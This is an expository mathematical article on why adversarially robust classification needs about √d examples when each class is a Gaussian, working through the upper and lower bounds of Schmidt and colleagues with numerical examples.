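# How many examples robust classification needs when each class is a Gaussian

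## Standard error, robust error and the number of examples each requires

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, and a learning algorithm builds the rule from labelled examples. A robust classifier must still assign the right label when an adversary changes the input slightly. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning a robust classifier can require much more data. In their model, each of two classes is a Gaussian in d dimensions, a bell-curve scatter around a central point. One labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. Learning one that also withstands small changes to every coordinate takes about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, and no learning algorithm can do it with fewer. The motivation for the work was an experiment in which a neural network resisted attack on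 nearly all its training photographs but on only 47% of new ones.

### Two kinds of error

An input is a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), such as the brightness of each pixel in a greyscale image. Its label y is +1 or −1, and pairs (x, y) come from some probability distribution. The standard error of a classifier f is the probability that f mislabels a new, unaltered example, P[f(x) ≠ y].

Robust error depends on what the adversary is allowed to do. The usual choice in this literature, and the one behind the √d result, is to let the adversary move each coordinate by at most ε, the attack budget. The points within reach form the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x, which is a square with sides of length 2ε in two dimensions and a cube in three. The robust error of f is the probability that at least one point x′ in the ball around a fresh example (x, y) has f(x′) ≠ y.

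Suppose a classifier answers with the sign of x₁ − 2x₂, and take the point (0.6, 0.2) with true label +1. The score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the answer is right. With ε = 0.1, the adversary can lower the first coordinate to 0.5 and raise the second to 0.3. The score is then 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the answer is wrong. This example therefore counts towards the robust error but not the standard error. With ε = 0.05, the adversary could move the point only as far as (0.55, 0.25), where the score is still 0.05, so the classifier would be robust at the original point.

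Robust error is never smaller than standard error, because the adversary can leave x unchanged. A classifier can have a robust error of 1/2 without learning anything. If the classes are equally common, a classifier that always answers +1 is wrong exactly half the time, and no perturbation can change its answer.

The definition also requires the classifier to predict the original label y after the input is perturbed. If the two classes overlap, a large enough ε can move a point to where the other class is more common, and predicting that class still counts as an error. Some authors count a perturbed input only if its true label has not changed. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) mention this stricter condition in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* but do not adopt it, and neither do Schmidt and colleagues.

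The adversary acts only at test time. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) distinguish this from data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the training examples. Here the training examples are clean, so any extra examples that robustness requires do not compensate for corrupted ones. Kumano (2026) uses the same setup in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, giving a model clean labelled examples of a new task and then a perturbed input to classify, and finds that robust prediction needs more clean examples than standard prediction does.

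A learning algorithm is any function that takes n labelled examples and returns a classifier. Its sample complexity is the n it needs to reach a given error. Because the examples are random, any algorithm can fail on an unlucky draw, so the definition must also specify how often the algorithm must succeed. Bubeck and colleagues require success with probability 2/3. The choice hardly matters, because cutting the failure probability to η multiplies n by only about log(1/η).

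### The worst perturbation of a linear classifier

A linear classifier has a weight vector w and answers with the sign of the score ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. It is right at (x, y) when y⟨w, x⟩ > 0 (a score of exactly zero counts as a mistake). For such classifiers one can write down the adversary's best move. If the adversary adds δ to the input, the signed score becomes

y⟨w, x + δ⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ + y w₁δ₁ + … + y w_d δ_d.

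Each δᵢ lies between −ε and ε, and the adversary can choose each one without regard to the others. The smallest value that y wᵢδᵢ can take is −ε|wᵢ|, and the adversary reaches it by moving coordinate i the full distance ε against the sign of its weight (with the sign reversed when y = −1). Adding up the damage gives −ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), or −ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ stands for the sum of the absolute weights. The classifier is therefore robust at (x, y) exactly when

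y⟨w, x⟩ > ε‖w‖₁.

In the example above, w = (1, −2), so ‖w‖₁ = 3. A perturbation budget of 0.1 can reduce the margin by up to 0.3, more than the original margin of 0.2.

‖w‖₁ is the dual norm of the ℓ∞ norm, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives the identity from Hölder's inequality, which also covers attacks limited in other norms. If the budget instead limited the Euclidean length of δ, the attack could reduce the margin by up to ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. The difference can be large. For 10,000 weights of size 1, ‖w‖₁ is 10,000 and ‖w‖₂ is 100.

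High dimension matters because the score is a sum over coordinates. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the largest change to any one coordinate stays at ε however many coordinates there are, while the change in the score grows in proportion to their number. Suppose d = 10,000, each weight is +1 or −1, and each input coordinate is 0.05 or −0.05. If 5,200 coordinates push the score towards the right answer and 4,800 push it the other way, the score in favour of the right answer is 260 − 240 = 20. An adversary with ε = 0.01, a fifth of the size of each coordinate, can lower that score by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, to −80. Random noise of the same size is harmless because, if a coin toss decides whether each coordinate goes up or down by 0.01, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by 0.01 × √10,000 = 1.

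Dimension alone does not make a classifier fragile, though. If all 10,000 coordinates had pointed the right way, the score would have been 500, and the same attack would have reduced it to 400. Robustness at a point depends on the ratio of the score to ‖w‖₁, which is the largest attack budget the classifier can withstand there. This ratio is 0.05 when every coordinate points the right way and 0.002 when 52% of them do. A classifier with many weights that carry little information about the class has a large ‖w‖₁ and a small score relative to it.

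Goodfellow and colleagues saw the effect in a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It mislabelled 1.6% of the unaltered images. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 against the classifier, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, it mislabelled 99%. No other attack within that limit is worse for a linear classifier, so 99% is its robust error on those images, not just a lower bound. Although 0.25 is a large change, the images are close to pure black and white, and people still read the altered digits easily. Training a neural network on randomly perturbed digits helped only slightly against the attack. The network still mislabelled 86% of attacked images, compared with 89% without such training and 18% after training on attacked images.

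For the Gaussian clouds the identity yields an exact formula. Let the cloud for y = +1 have its centre at θ and the cloud for y = −1 at −θ, with noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Then y⟨w, x⟩ is a single Gaussian number with mean ⟨w, θ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, and the robust error is the probability that it comes out at or below ε‖w‖₁:

robust error = Φ( (ε‖w‖₁ − ⟨w, θ⟩) / (σ‖w‖₂) ),

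where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The formula appears in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), and setting ε = 0 in it gives the standard error. A search over infinitely many perturbations has become a comparison of three numbers.

### What a lower bound rules out

We can show that n examples are enough by analysing a single algorithm that succeeds with them, but showing that n examples are too few requires ruling out every possible algorithm. An information-theoretic lower bound does this by treating the algorithm as an arbitrary function of the data, with no limit on computation time. If n examples look much the same under several possible values of θ, and those values call for different classifiers, no algorithm can reliably choose the right one. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, describes the resulting threshold as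 the line below which no algorithm can succeed.

A meaningful bound for every algorithm has to cover a family of possible θ, because for any one fixed θ, some algorithm ignores the data and outputs the best classifier for that θ, so it needs no examples. One way to do this is to judge an algorithm by its worst case, the largest expected error over all θ in the family. The other is to choose a prior, a probability distribution over θ, and judge the algorithm by its average error when θ is drawn from that prior.

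A bound on the average is also a bound on the worst case, because a maximum is never smaller than a mean. Write R(θ, A) for the expected robust error of algorithm A when the true centre is θ. For any prior,

average of R(θ, A) over the prior ≤ maximum of R(θ, A) over θ.

An algorithm with an error of 10% at one value of θ and 50% at another has a worst-case error of 50% and, if the two values are equally likely, an average error of 30%. An algorithm's average error can't exceed its worst-case error, so if no algorithm averages below 30%, none has a worst case below 30%. *Minimax estimation* (Hoff, 2013) minimizes each side of this inequality over all algorithms. This shows that the Bayes risk, the smallest average error any algorithm can achieve under a given prior on θ, is at most the minimax risk, the smallest achievable worst-case error. Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science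 remark that essentially all lower-bound techniques come down to choosing a good prior.

The prior makes the problem computable. Bayes' rule combines it with the examples to give a posterior, the distribution of θ given what the learner has seen. An algorithm has only those examples, so its average error cannot be lower than that of the best classifier under the posterior. Schmidt and colleagues use this argument with a prior that draws each coordinate of θ from a standard Gaussian. Their bound still allows an algorithm to do well for a few values of θ and badly for the rest.

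### Existence, learning and computation

A trained classifier may be fragile for several reasons, which are easy to confuse. Bubeck and colleagues list four: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

Whether a robust classifier exists depends only on the distribution. The robust Bayes error is the smallest robust error any classifier can achieve when the distribution is known exactly. For the two Gaussian clouds, it is 1/2 when ε is at least as large as the absolute value of every coordinate of θ, because the adversary can then center both clouds at the origin, making them indistinguishable. Kumano, who studies attacks of limited Euclidean length, excludes the corresponding case by assumption. For natural images, Bubeck and colleagues take human vision as evidence that robust classifiers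 exist, since people make few mistakes on images that fool machines.

Learnability concerns the number of examples, n. A robust classifier may exist even when n is too small to identify it, and the √d theorem describes a case of this kind. Bubeck and colleagues find this explanation unconvincing because of a general theorem they prove. If every distribution in a family has a robust classifier, then a learner can find one that is nearly as good from a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate distributions. The probability of failing to rule out a given bad candidate shrinks exponentially with n, so the learner is likely to rule out all of them unless their number is exponential in n. The hard case of Schmidt and colleagues amounts to about 2^d candidate distributions, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough. This is consistent with the √d theorem.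 The disagreement is over whether a requirement that grows like a power of d is too much. It is acceptable by the standards of complexity theory, but may be impossible to meet for someone with a fixed collection of images.

The method behind that general theorem tries every candidate, which is infeasible when there are 2^d of them. Even when the data are sufficient to determine an answer, there may be no known practical way to compute it. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) gives an example from outside classification. Suppose we toss a coin for each pair of a million points to decide whether to link them, then secretly pick a group and link all its members to one another. If the group has fewer than about 40 members, no procedure can reliably detect it. Above that size, exhaustive search can find it, but the known fast algorithms need a group on the scale of 1,000.

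Robust classification can also have such a middle zone. Bubeck and colleagues construct a task that a simple linear classifier learns quickly in the ordinary sense. Given unlimited time, a learner can also solve it robustly from a moderate number of examples. But any algorithm that works through statistical queries, meaning approximate averages over the data, needs exponentially many queries to become robust. Most standard training methods work this way, though nearest-neighbour methods do not. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) summarises a follow-up result that relies on cryptographic assumptions instead. In that result, a fast robust classifier exists, but learning any useful robust classifier is infeasible.

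This computational difficulty does not arise with the two Gaussian classes. The classifier that needs only about √d examples takes its weights from an average of the training data, which a computer can calculate almost instantly, so the gap comes entirely from a shortage of examples.

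## The two-Gaussian model and what the average of the examples achieves

In the Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = yθ + σg, where g is a vector of d independent standard normal entries. The learner does not know θ. Multiplying a linear classifier's weight vector w by a positive number doesn't change its predictions, so learning the classifier means estimating a direction.

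Multiplying an input by its label removes the label from the problem. The product yx equals θ plus noise, and flipping the sign of Gaussian noise does not change its distribution. Each labelled example is therefore one noisy measurement of θ, whichever class it came from. The mean classifier averages these measurements:

w = (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)/n = θ + (σ/√n)g,

where g is again a list of standard normal numbers. Averaging n examples leaves θ in place and divides the noise by √n.

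Write Q(t) = 1 − Φ(t) for the upper tail, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. In this notation, the formula for linear classifiers reads

robust error = Q( (⟨w, θ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) ).

To analyse the mean classifier, we need to know how ⟨w, θ⟩, ‖w‖₁ and ‖w‖₂ grow with d, σ and n.

### The units and the noise level

Schmidt and colleagues fix the length of the mean at ‖θ‖₂ = √d. The squared coordinates of θ then average 1, so a typical coordinate has size 1, and ε measures the attack as a fraction of that size. This choice only sets the units, because multiplying the inputs, θ, σ and ε by the same number changes neither kind of error. If the class means differ from their midpoint by about 0.05 in a typical pixel, and the adversary can change each pixel by 0.01, then ε = 0.2.

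The length of θ does not determine how the signal is spread over the coordinates. Every coordinate could be +1 or −1, or one could be √d and the rest zero. The spread does not affect standard error, because the noise is the same in all directions and we can rotate the axes until θ points along the first one. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) sets up its version of the argument this way. We can't rotate the axes for robust error, because the ℓ∞ ball is a cube, and a rotated cube is a different set of perturbations.

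The model is only interesting if a robust classifier exists. One does for any ε comfortably below 1. Take w = θ. Its ℓ₁ norm is at most d, with equality when every coordinate is ±1, so its robust error is at most

Q( (1 − ε)√d/σ ).

With d = 10,000, σ = 10 and ε = 1/4, this is Q(7.5), or about 3 in 100 trillion. Someone who knew θ could classify almost perfectly under attack, so any difficulty must come from learning θ.

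The noise level in the theorems is of order d^(1/4), which is 10 when d = 10,000. At that level, a classifier that used only one coordinate of size 1 would be wrong 46% of the time, but the 10,000 coordinates together separate the classes with near certainty. Schmidt and colleagues chose this level because it is about the most noise at which one example still yields an accurate classifier, so they could compare the robust problem with a standard problem that needs only one example. *Robust Alignment* (2026), which studies the tension between accuracy and robustness in trained networks, analyses the same model with the same length of θ and the same cap on the noise.

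### One example is enough for standard accuracy

With a single example, w = yx = θ + σg. Its inner product with the true mean is

⟨w, θ⟩ = ‖θ‖₂² + σ⟨g, θ⟩ = d + σ√d·z,

where z is one standard normal number. The second term is small next to d as long as σ is well below √d, so ⟨w, θ⟩ is about d. For the length of w,

‖w‖₂² = d + 2σ⟨g, θ⟩ + σ²‖g‖₂².

Here ‖g‖₂² is a sum of d squares that average 1, so it is close to d, and the middle term is again comparatively small. Hence ‖w‖₂ is about √(d(1 + σ²)). Putting both into the formula with ε = 0 gives

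standard error ≈ Q( √d / (σ√(1 + σ²)) ).

Once σ is well above 1, the denominator is close to σ². One factor of σ comes from the noise in the fresh input and the other from the noise in the weight vector. If θ were known, only the first factor would appear, and the classes would stay distinguishable until σ approached √d. Because the learner has to apply a noisy w to a noisy x, the limit is σ² ≈ √d, or σ ≈ d^(1/4).

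For d = 10,000, one example quickly stops being useful as σ grows. The standard error is about 0.004% at σ = 5, 1% at σ = 6.5, 16% at σ = 10 and 46% at σ = 30. A classifier that used the true θ would err only 0.04% of the time at σ = 30, so the classes are still far apart, but one example is too little to estimate the direction between them accurately.

With one example, d^(1/4) is the right order for every learning algorithm, not just this simple one. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derive the smallest average error that any algorithm can reach when the coordinates of θ come from a Gaussian prior. (They hold the noise at 1 and shrink θ instead, so their parameter m corresponds to σ².) With no adversary and one example, their formula again gives about Q(√d/(σ√(1 + σ²))), because under this prior the posterior mean, the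 learner's best estimate of θ, is yx/(1 + σ²), which points in the same direction as yx.

The calculation so far relies on typical values. To turn it into a theorem, Schmidt and colleagues replace each "about" with an inequality that holds with high probability. The inner product ⟨w, θ⟩ is at least d/2 unless z falls below −√d/(2σ), which has probability at most exp(−d/(8σ²)). The length ‖w‖₂ is at most (1 + 2σ)√d unless the noise vector is twice its usual length, which has probability at most exp(−d/2). When both hold,

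⟨w, θ⟩/‖w‖₂ ≥ √d/(2 + 4σ).

The standard bound Q(t) ≤ exp(−t²/2) then limits the error to exp(−d/(2σ²(2 + 4σ)²)). It remains to ask how small σ must be for this to fall below a target β. The condition they give is

σ ≤ d^(1/4) / (5√log(1/β)),

with log the natural logarithm. For any target β up to 1/e (about 37%), the condition makes 2 + 4σ at most 3d^(1/4). The denominator 2σ²(2 + 4σ)² is then at most (18/25)·d/log(1/β), so the error is below β. The guarantee fails with probability at most 2exp(−d/(8(σ² + 1))) over the draw of the single training example.

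For β = 1%, the condition is σ ≤ d^(1/4)/10.7, which allows σ up to 0.93 at d = 10,000. The approximate formula puts the true limit near 6.5, so the theorem's limit is too low by a factor of about seven, though it grows with the correct power of d.

The argument doesn't require the baseline to be exactly one example. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) sets the noise to σ = (n₀d)^(1/4), so that about n₀ examples are needed to reach a useful standard error. The case above is n₀ = 1. Noise of 30 in 10,000 dimensions corresponds to n₀ = 81, and averaging 81 examples lowers the standard error from 46% with one example to about 17%.

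### The average of n examples resists attack

Under attack, the classifier's score loses ε‖w‖₁. Among vectors of a given Euclidean length, the ℓ₁ norm is largest when all the weights have the same size, and then ‖w‖₁ = √d·‖w‖₂. Rescale w to length 1, which changes no answers. The penalty is then at most ε√d, whatever the learner has estimated, and the robust error satisfies

robust error ≤ Q( (⟨w, θ⟩ − ε√d)/σ ) for a unit vector w.

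The mean classifier w is robust once its inner product with θ exceeds ε√d by a few multiples of σ. The largest possible inner product is √d, reached when w points exactly along θ. The inner product therefore needs to be only a little more than a fraction ε of its maximum.

With n examples the noise in w is σ/√n instead of σ. The two inequalities from the one-example proof become ⟨w, θ⟩ ≥ d(1 − 1/(2√n)) and ‖w‖₂ ≤ √d(1 + 2σ/√n) before rescaling, with the same failure probabilities. After rescaling, the inner product is at least

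√d · (2√n − 1)/(2√n + 4σ).

The fraction climbs towards 1 as n grows. Requiring it to cover both the penalty and the noise in the fresh input shows that the robust error is at most β whenever

ε ≤ (2√n − 1)/(2√n + 4σ) − σ√(2 log(1/β))/√d.

Schmidt and colleagues then simplify this for a robust error of 1%. Suppose ‖θ‖₂ = √d and σ ≤ d^(1/4)/32. With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−d/(8(σ² + 1))), the mean classifier has robust error at most 1% if

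- n ≥ 1, for ε ≤ d^(−1/4)/4;
- n ≥ 64ε²√d, for d^(−1/4)/4 ≤ ε ≤ 1/4.

In 10,000 dimensions, this guarantees that one example is enough for budgets up to 0.025, 64 are enough for a budget of 0.1, and 400 are enough for a budget of 0.25. The result holds for every θ of the stated length, without a prior on θ, and the classifier can be computed without ε or σ.

A short calculation confirms the constants. For β = 1%, √(2 log 100) is about 3.03, so under the cap on σ the subtracted term is at most 1/(8d^(1/4)). With n = 1, the fraction is 1/(2 + 4σ), which is at least 0.47d^(−1/4). Subtracting 0.125d^(−1/4) leaves more than 0.34d^(−1/4), which exceeds every budget up to d^(−1/4)/4. With n = 64ε²√d, we have 2√n = 16εd^(1/4). This is at least 4 because ε is at least d^(−1/4)/4, so subtracting 1 leaves at least 12εd^(1/4). The denominator is at most 4.125d^(1/4) because ε is at most 1/4. The fraction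 is therefore more than 2.4ε and the subtracted term is at most 0.5ε, so the difference exceeds ε.

At ε = d^(−1/4)/4 the second line gives n = 4 while the first gives n = 1. That jump comes from the rounding in the proof. The number 64 is also far from the truth. With typical values in place of the inequalities, the inner product of the unit vector is about √d/√(1 + σ²/n), and it passes ε√d when

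n > ε²σ²/(1 − ε²).

At the highest noise level the theorem allows, σ = d^(1/4)/32, this is roughly ε²√d/1,000. In 10,000 dimensions with ε = 1/4, a single example makes the robust error negligible at that noise level, although the theorem guarantees robustness only with 400 or more. Carmon and colleagues prove a tighter version for the larger noise σ = d^(1/4). They show that 4ε²√d examples bring the expected robust error down to 0.1%, provided that ε²√d is above some constant, which they do not compute.

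So the upper bound is best read as a limit on how fast the required number of examples grows. In this regime, the mean classifier needs at most a constant times ε²√d examples. The matching lower bound implies that no algorithm can do much better.

### Why an accurate classifier can still be fragile

In this example, d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, the noise is σ = 5 and the budget is ε = 1/4. The table compares a classifier that uses the true θ with mean classifiers trained on one and on four examples. All entries are for typical draws of the training data.

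| | w = θ | One example | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for the right answer, ⟨w, θ⟩ | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Spread of the score, σ‖w‖₂ | 500 | 2,550 | 1,350 |
| Loss under attack, ε‖w‖₁ | 2,500 | 10,170 | 5,380 |
| Standard error | below 10⁻⁸⁰ | 0.004% | below 10⁻¹² |
| Robust error | below 10⁻⁵⁰ | 53% | 0.03% |

After one example, the classifier mislabels about one ordinary input in 23,000, but the adversary can make it mislabel more than half of all ordinary inputs. Its weight vector w is mostly noise. Each weight is the sum of a signal of size 1 and a random number of typical size 5, so it has the correct sign only 58% of the time. The angle between w and θ is about 79 degrees.

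This noise has little effect on ⟨w, θ⟩. It is as likely to raise a given coordinate's contribution as to lower it, so over 10,000 coordinates the errors nearly cancel, leaving a typical error of 500 in a total of 10,000. The noise does not cancel in ‖w‖₁, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, and a large weight helps the adversary just as much when noise produced it. The noise raises this sum from 10,000 to about 40,700.

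Cagnetta and colleagues make the source of the damage explicit. Write w = θ + η, where η is the noise in the weights, and let δ be the perturbation of an input x with label +1. The attacked score splits into four terms:

⟨w, x + δ⟩ = ⟨θ, x⟩ + ⟨η, x⟩ + ⟨θ, δ⟩ + ⟨η, δ⟩.

The first term is the useful signal, about 10,000 in the example. The second is random with mean zero. The worst perturbation lowers the score by 10,170. Only about 400 of this comes from ⟨θ, δ⟩, the part that acts on the true signal. The other 9,770 or so comes from ⟨η, δ⟩, where the adversary exploits errors in the classifier's weights. In general, ⟨η, δ⟩ can reach about 0.8εσd/√n in magnitude, and keeping it below the signal d requires n to be above roughly 0.64ε²σ². When σ is of order d^(1/4), this bound is of order ε²√d, as in the theorem.

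Averaging four examples, as in the last column, reduces this term by halving the noise in each weight. The loss under attack falls from just above the average score to about half of it, and the robust error drops from 53% to 0.03%. With two examples, the robust error would be 7%.

The noise in the weights increases ‖w‖₂ as well as ‖w‖₁, but the same weights are good enough for standard classification and useless for robust classification, because standard classification has more room for noise to begin with. With w = θ, the average score is 20 times its spread. The noise from training on one example cuts that ratio by a factor of about 5, to 3.9, which still means very few errors. But with w = θ the average score is only 4 times the loss under attack, so a cut by a factor of about 4 leaves no room. The imbalance is worse in higher dimensions. The first ratio, √d/σ, grows like d^(1/4) and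 so keeps pace with the noise, while the second may not exceed 1/ε, however large d is. With 100 million dimensions and σ = 50, a classifier trained on one example has almost the same standard error as before, but for θ with coordinates ±1 the loss under attack at ε = 1/4 is ten times the average score.

When the signal is spread over all the coordinates, the standard and robust errors both depend mainly on the ratio ⟨w, θ⟩/(σ‖w‖₂), as Carmon and colleagues point out, so bringing w closer to θ improves both. A linear classifier with a small enough standard error is therefore also robust. In the example, the standard error must be below Q(ε√d/σ) = Q(5), about 3 in 10 million, even to guarantee that the adversary succeeds less than half the time. An ordinary test set is too small to distinguish such a classifier from one that errs once in 23,000 inputs. More examples bring w closer to the direction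 of θ, but that is not always the most robust direction, because an adversary can erase any coordinate of θ smaller than ε.

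## Why no learning algorithm can be robust with few examples

At the noise level σ ≈ d^(1/4), the mean classifier resists attack once it has a constant times ε²√d examples. Nothing in that calculation prevents a cleverer algorithm from managing with far fewer. Schmidt and colleagues showed that none can, up to a logarithmic factor. Suppose the coordinates of θ are independent draws from a standard Gaussian, and an algorithm sees n labelled examples. Whatever it does with them, its expected robust error is at least

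½ · P[ √(n/(σ² + n)) · ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε ],

where v is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers and ‖v‖∞ is the largest absolute value among them. When n is small compared with σ², the square root is small, the event is almost certain, and the bound is close to 1/2. The proof needs only Bayes' rule and one well-chosen perturbation.

### What the examples reveal about θ

As before, multiplying each training input by its label gives n measurements of θ, each with noise σ. Let z̄ be their average, which is also the weight vector of the mean classifier. The labels alone carry no information about θ because they are coin tosses.

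For Gaussians, Bayes' rule amounts to adding precisions, where precision is one divided by the variance. The prior on each coordinate of θ has precision 1, and the average of n measurements has precision n/σ². The posterior is therefore a Gaussian with variance σ²/(σ² + n) in each coordinate, and its centre is the posterior mean

θ̂ = n/(σ² + n) · z̄.

When d = 100 million, σ = 50 and ε = 1/4, one example is enough for a standard error of about 0.003%. But θ̂ is then only z̄/2,501, and the variance of each coordinate has fallen only from 1 to 0.9996. The example gives almost no information about any single coordinate, and the learner classifies well only because it combines weak evidence from all 100 million.

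Now consider a fresh example with label y. Its input is yθ plus noise, and the learner is uncertain about both parts. Given the training examples, the input is a Gaussian centred at yθ̂, with variance

s² = σ² + σ²/(σ² + n)

in every coordinate. This predictive distribution averages over every θ that could have produced the training data. The true class means in the example lie about 10,000 from the origin, while θ̂ lies only about 200 from it.

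The proof can use the predictive distribution because the classifier depends on θ only through the training examples. Once we fix those examples, the classifier is fixed too, so we can average its robust error over the posterior for θ. Averaging the result over training sets gives the original expected robust error, because only the order of averaging has changed. The argument holds even if the algorithm is given the prior, σ and ε. If the algorithm is randomized, the argument applies to each outcome of its random choices.

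### Moving both classes to the origin

Let A₊ be the set of inputs the classifier labels +1, and A₋ the set it labels −1. Suppose every coordinate of θ̂ is at most ε in absolute value. The adversary can then subtract θ̂ from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Under the predictive distribution, both classes then follow the same Gaussian G, with mean zero and variance s² in every coordinate.

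The classifier mislabels an attacked positive example if it lands in A₋, and an attacked negative example if it lands in A₊. The probability of an error is

½ G(A₋) + ½ G(A₊) = ½,

because every point belongs to exactly one of the two regions. Their shape makes no difference, so the argument covers neural networks and nearest-neighbour rules as well as linear classifiers. An adversary that tailors its perturbation to the classifier can only do more damage. The expected robust error, given these training examples, is therefore at least 1/2.

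If some coordinate of θ̂ exceeds ε, this perturbation is outside the budget, and the proof counts the error as zero. This can understate the learner's error, since the adversary could still bring the two classes close together. Bhagoji and colleagues later accounted for these cases, which removes the logarithm from the result.

The last step is to find the probability that θ̂ is small enough. Averaged over the prior, each coordinate of z̄ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1 + σ²/n, where the 1 comes from θ and the rest from noise. Since θ̂ is z̄ multiplied by n/(σ² + n), each of its coordinates has variance n/(σ² + n). So θ̂ has the same distribution as √(n/(σ² + n))·v, and the bound stated above is half the probability that the largest coordinate of θ̂ is at most ε.

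### How many examples the bound rules out

The table gives the bound for the same 100 million dimensions, with σ = 50 and ε = 1/4.

| Examples | Typical size of a coordinate of θ̂ | Typical size of its largest coordinate | Lower bound on robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.12 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.23 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.26 | 6% |
| 6 | 0.049 | 0.28 | below 0.001% |

The bound rules out robust learning only until the largest coordinate of θ̂ exceeds the perturbation budget. One example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but no algorithm can learn a robust one from four. The mean classifier needs a little over 100 examples under this prior, so the minimum number needed for robustness is between 5 and that figure.

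A general condition on n follows from a bound on ‖v‖∞. The probability that one standard normal number exceeds t in absolute value is at most exp(−t²/2), so the probability that any of d such numbers does is at most d·exp(−t²/2). For t = 2√(2 log d), this is d⁻³, which is at most 1/d. The event in the theorem is then almost certain if √(n/(σ² + n)) · 2√(2 log d) ≤ ε. Since n/(σ² + n) is at most n/σ², it is enough that

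n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 log d).

Under this condition, every algorithm has expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2. When σ is proportional to d^(1/4), the right-hand side of the condition is a constant times ε²√d/log d. This differs from the number of examples the mean classifier needs by a constant factor and a factor of log d.

Choosing t = 2√(log d) improves the constant from 8 to 4 and makes the failure probability at most 1/d. In the example, the condition with 8 covers one training example, the condition with 4 covers two, and the original formula covers four.

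In lower dimensions, the formula can give no useful bound. With d = 10,000, σ = 10 and ε = 1/4, the largest coordinate of θ̂ is already about 0.4 after one example, so the theorem does not rule out robust learning from a single example. The theorem is mainly useful for showing how the number of examples required grows with d.

### What the prior assumes

The length of θ is fixed at √d in the upper bound, while θ is drawn at random in the lower bound. This makes little difference, because a vector of d standard normal numbers has length √d, give or take about 0.7. Robust classifiers still exist, since in the example a classifier built with knowledge of θ would keep about 80% of its average score under attack.

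A more serious objection is that the prior, which is centred at zero and spread equally in all directions, gives the learner no idea where θ lies. The adversary therefore has to cancel only what the learner gets from the examples. If the learner instead began with a good guess θ₀, whose coordinates have size about 1, the posterior mean would be θ₀ plus a small correction, and an adversary with ε = 1/4 could not bring it to zero. With a good enough guess, the learner could be robust without any examples.

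Schmidt and colleagues accept this. They write that robust classification of real images could need fewer examples than the bound if the noise is smaller than in the model, or if an algorithm works for the values of θ that occur in practice while failing for most others. Such an algorithm would have prior information about θ, perhaps from the network's design. How much of this information image models contain is an empirical question, discussed in a later section.

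Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) point out in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* that the proof also depends on the prior being Gaussian, because the posterior for θ is otherwise intractable. They use a different method, described later, to obtain a worst-case bound that needs no prior.

A similar lower bound holds for some non-Gaussian data. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove a bound of the same order, ε²√d/log d, for inputs made by passing a Gaussian through a nonlinear map, as many image generators do. Their theorem again assumes that the Gaussian's mean is drawn from a standard Gaussian prior, so it does not cover learners that start with more information about the mean.

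### Hard values of θ and the limit of 1/2

The theorem bounds the expected robust error averaged over θ. Since the worst case is at least as bad as the average, every algorithm has some θ for which its expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2. This θ depends on the algorithm, and no single θ is hard for all of them.

The average error limits how often an algorithm can succeed. Suppose its robust error is at most 1% in a share p of cases, where each case is a random choice of θ and training set. Its error in the other cases is at most 100%, so its average error is at most 0.01p + (1 − p). The theorem puts that average at about 1/2 or more, so p is at most about 50.5%. An algorithm with too few examples therefore cannot be robust for a large majority of θ, although this argument alone does not rule out robustness for half of them.

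No proof can raise the bound above 1/2, because the bound has to hold for every algorithm, including the constant classifier, which ignores the data and has a robust error of exactly 1/2. Other classifiers can do much worse. In the 100-million-dimensional example with one training example, an attack lowers the mean classifier's score by ten times the score's average, so the robust error is practically 100%.

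The proof also shows that the expected robust errors on positive and negative examples add up to at least 1 whenever θ̂ is within the budget, because G(A₋) and G(A₊) add up to 1. If that error is 10% on one class, it is at least 90% on the other. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that a stronger result holds for classifiers that are accurate on unaltered data, but they leave open whether such classifiers must fail on almost all inputs when trained on too few examples to be robust.

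### Unlabelled examples

The theorem assumes that every training example has a label. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai et al., 2019) proves that, in the same Gaussian model, one labelled example suffices if the learner also has enough unlabelled ones. Each unlabelled input comes from the Gaussian around θ or the one around −θ. With many such inputs, the learner can estimate the line through the two centres, then use a labelled example to help decide which centre belongs to which class.

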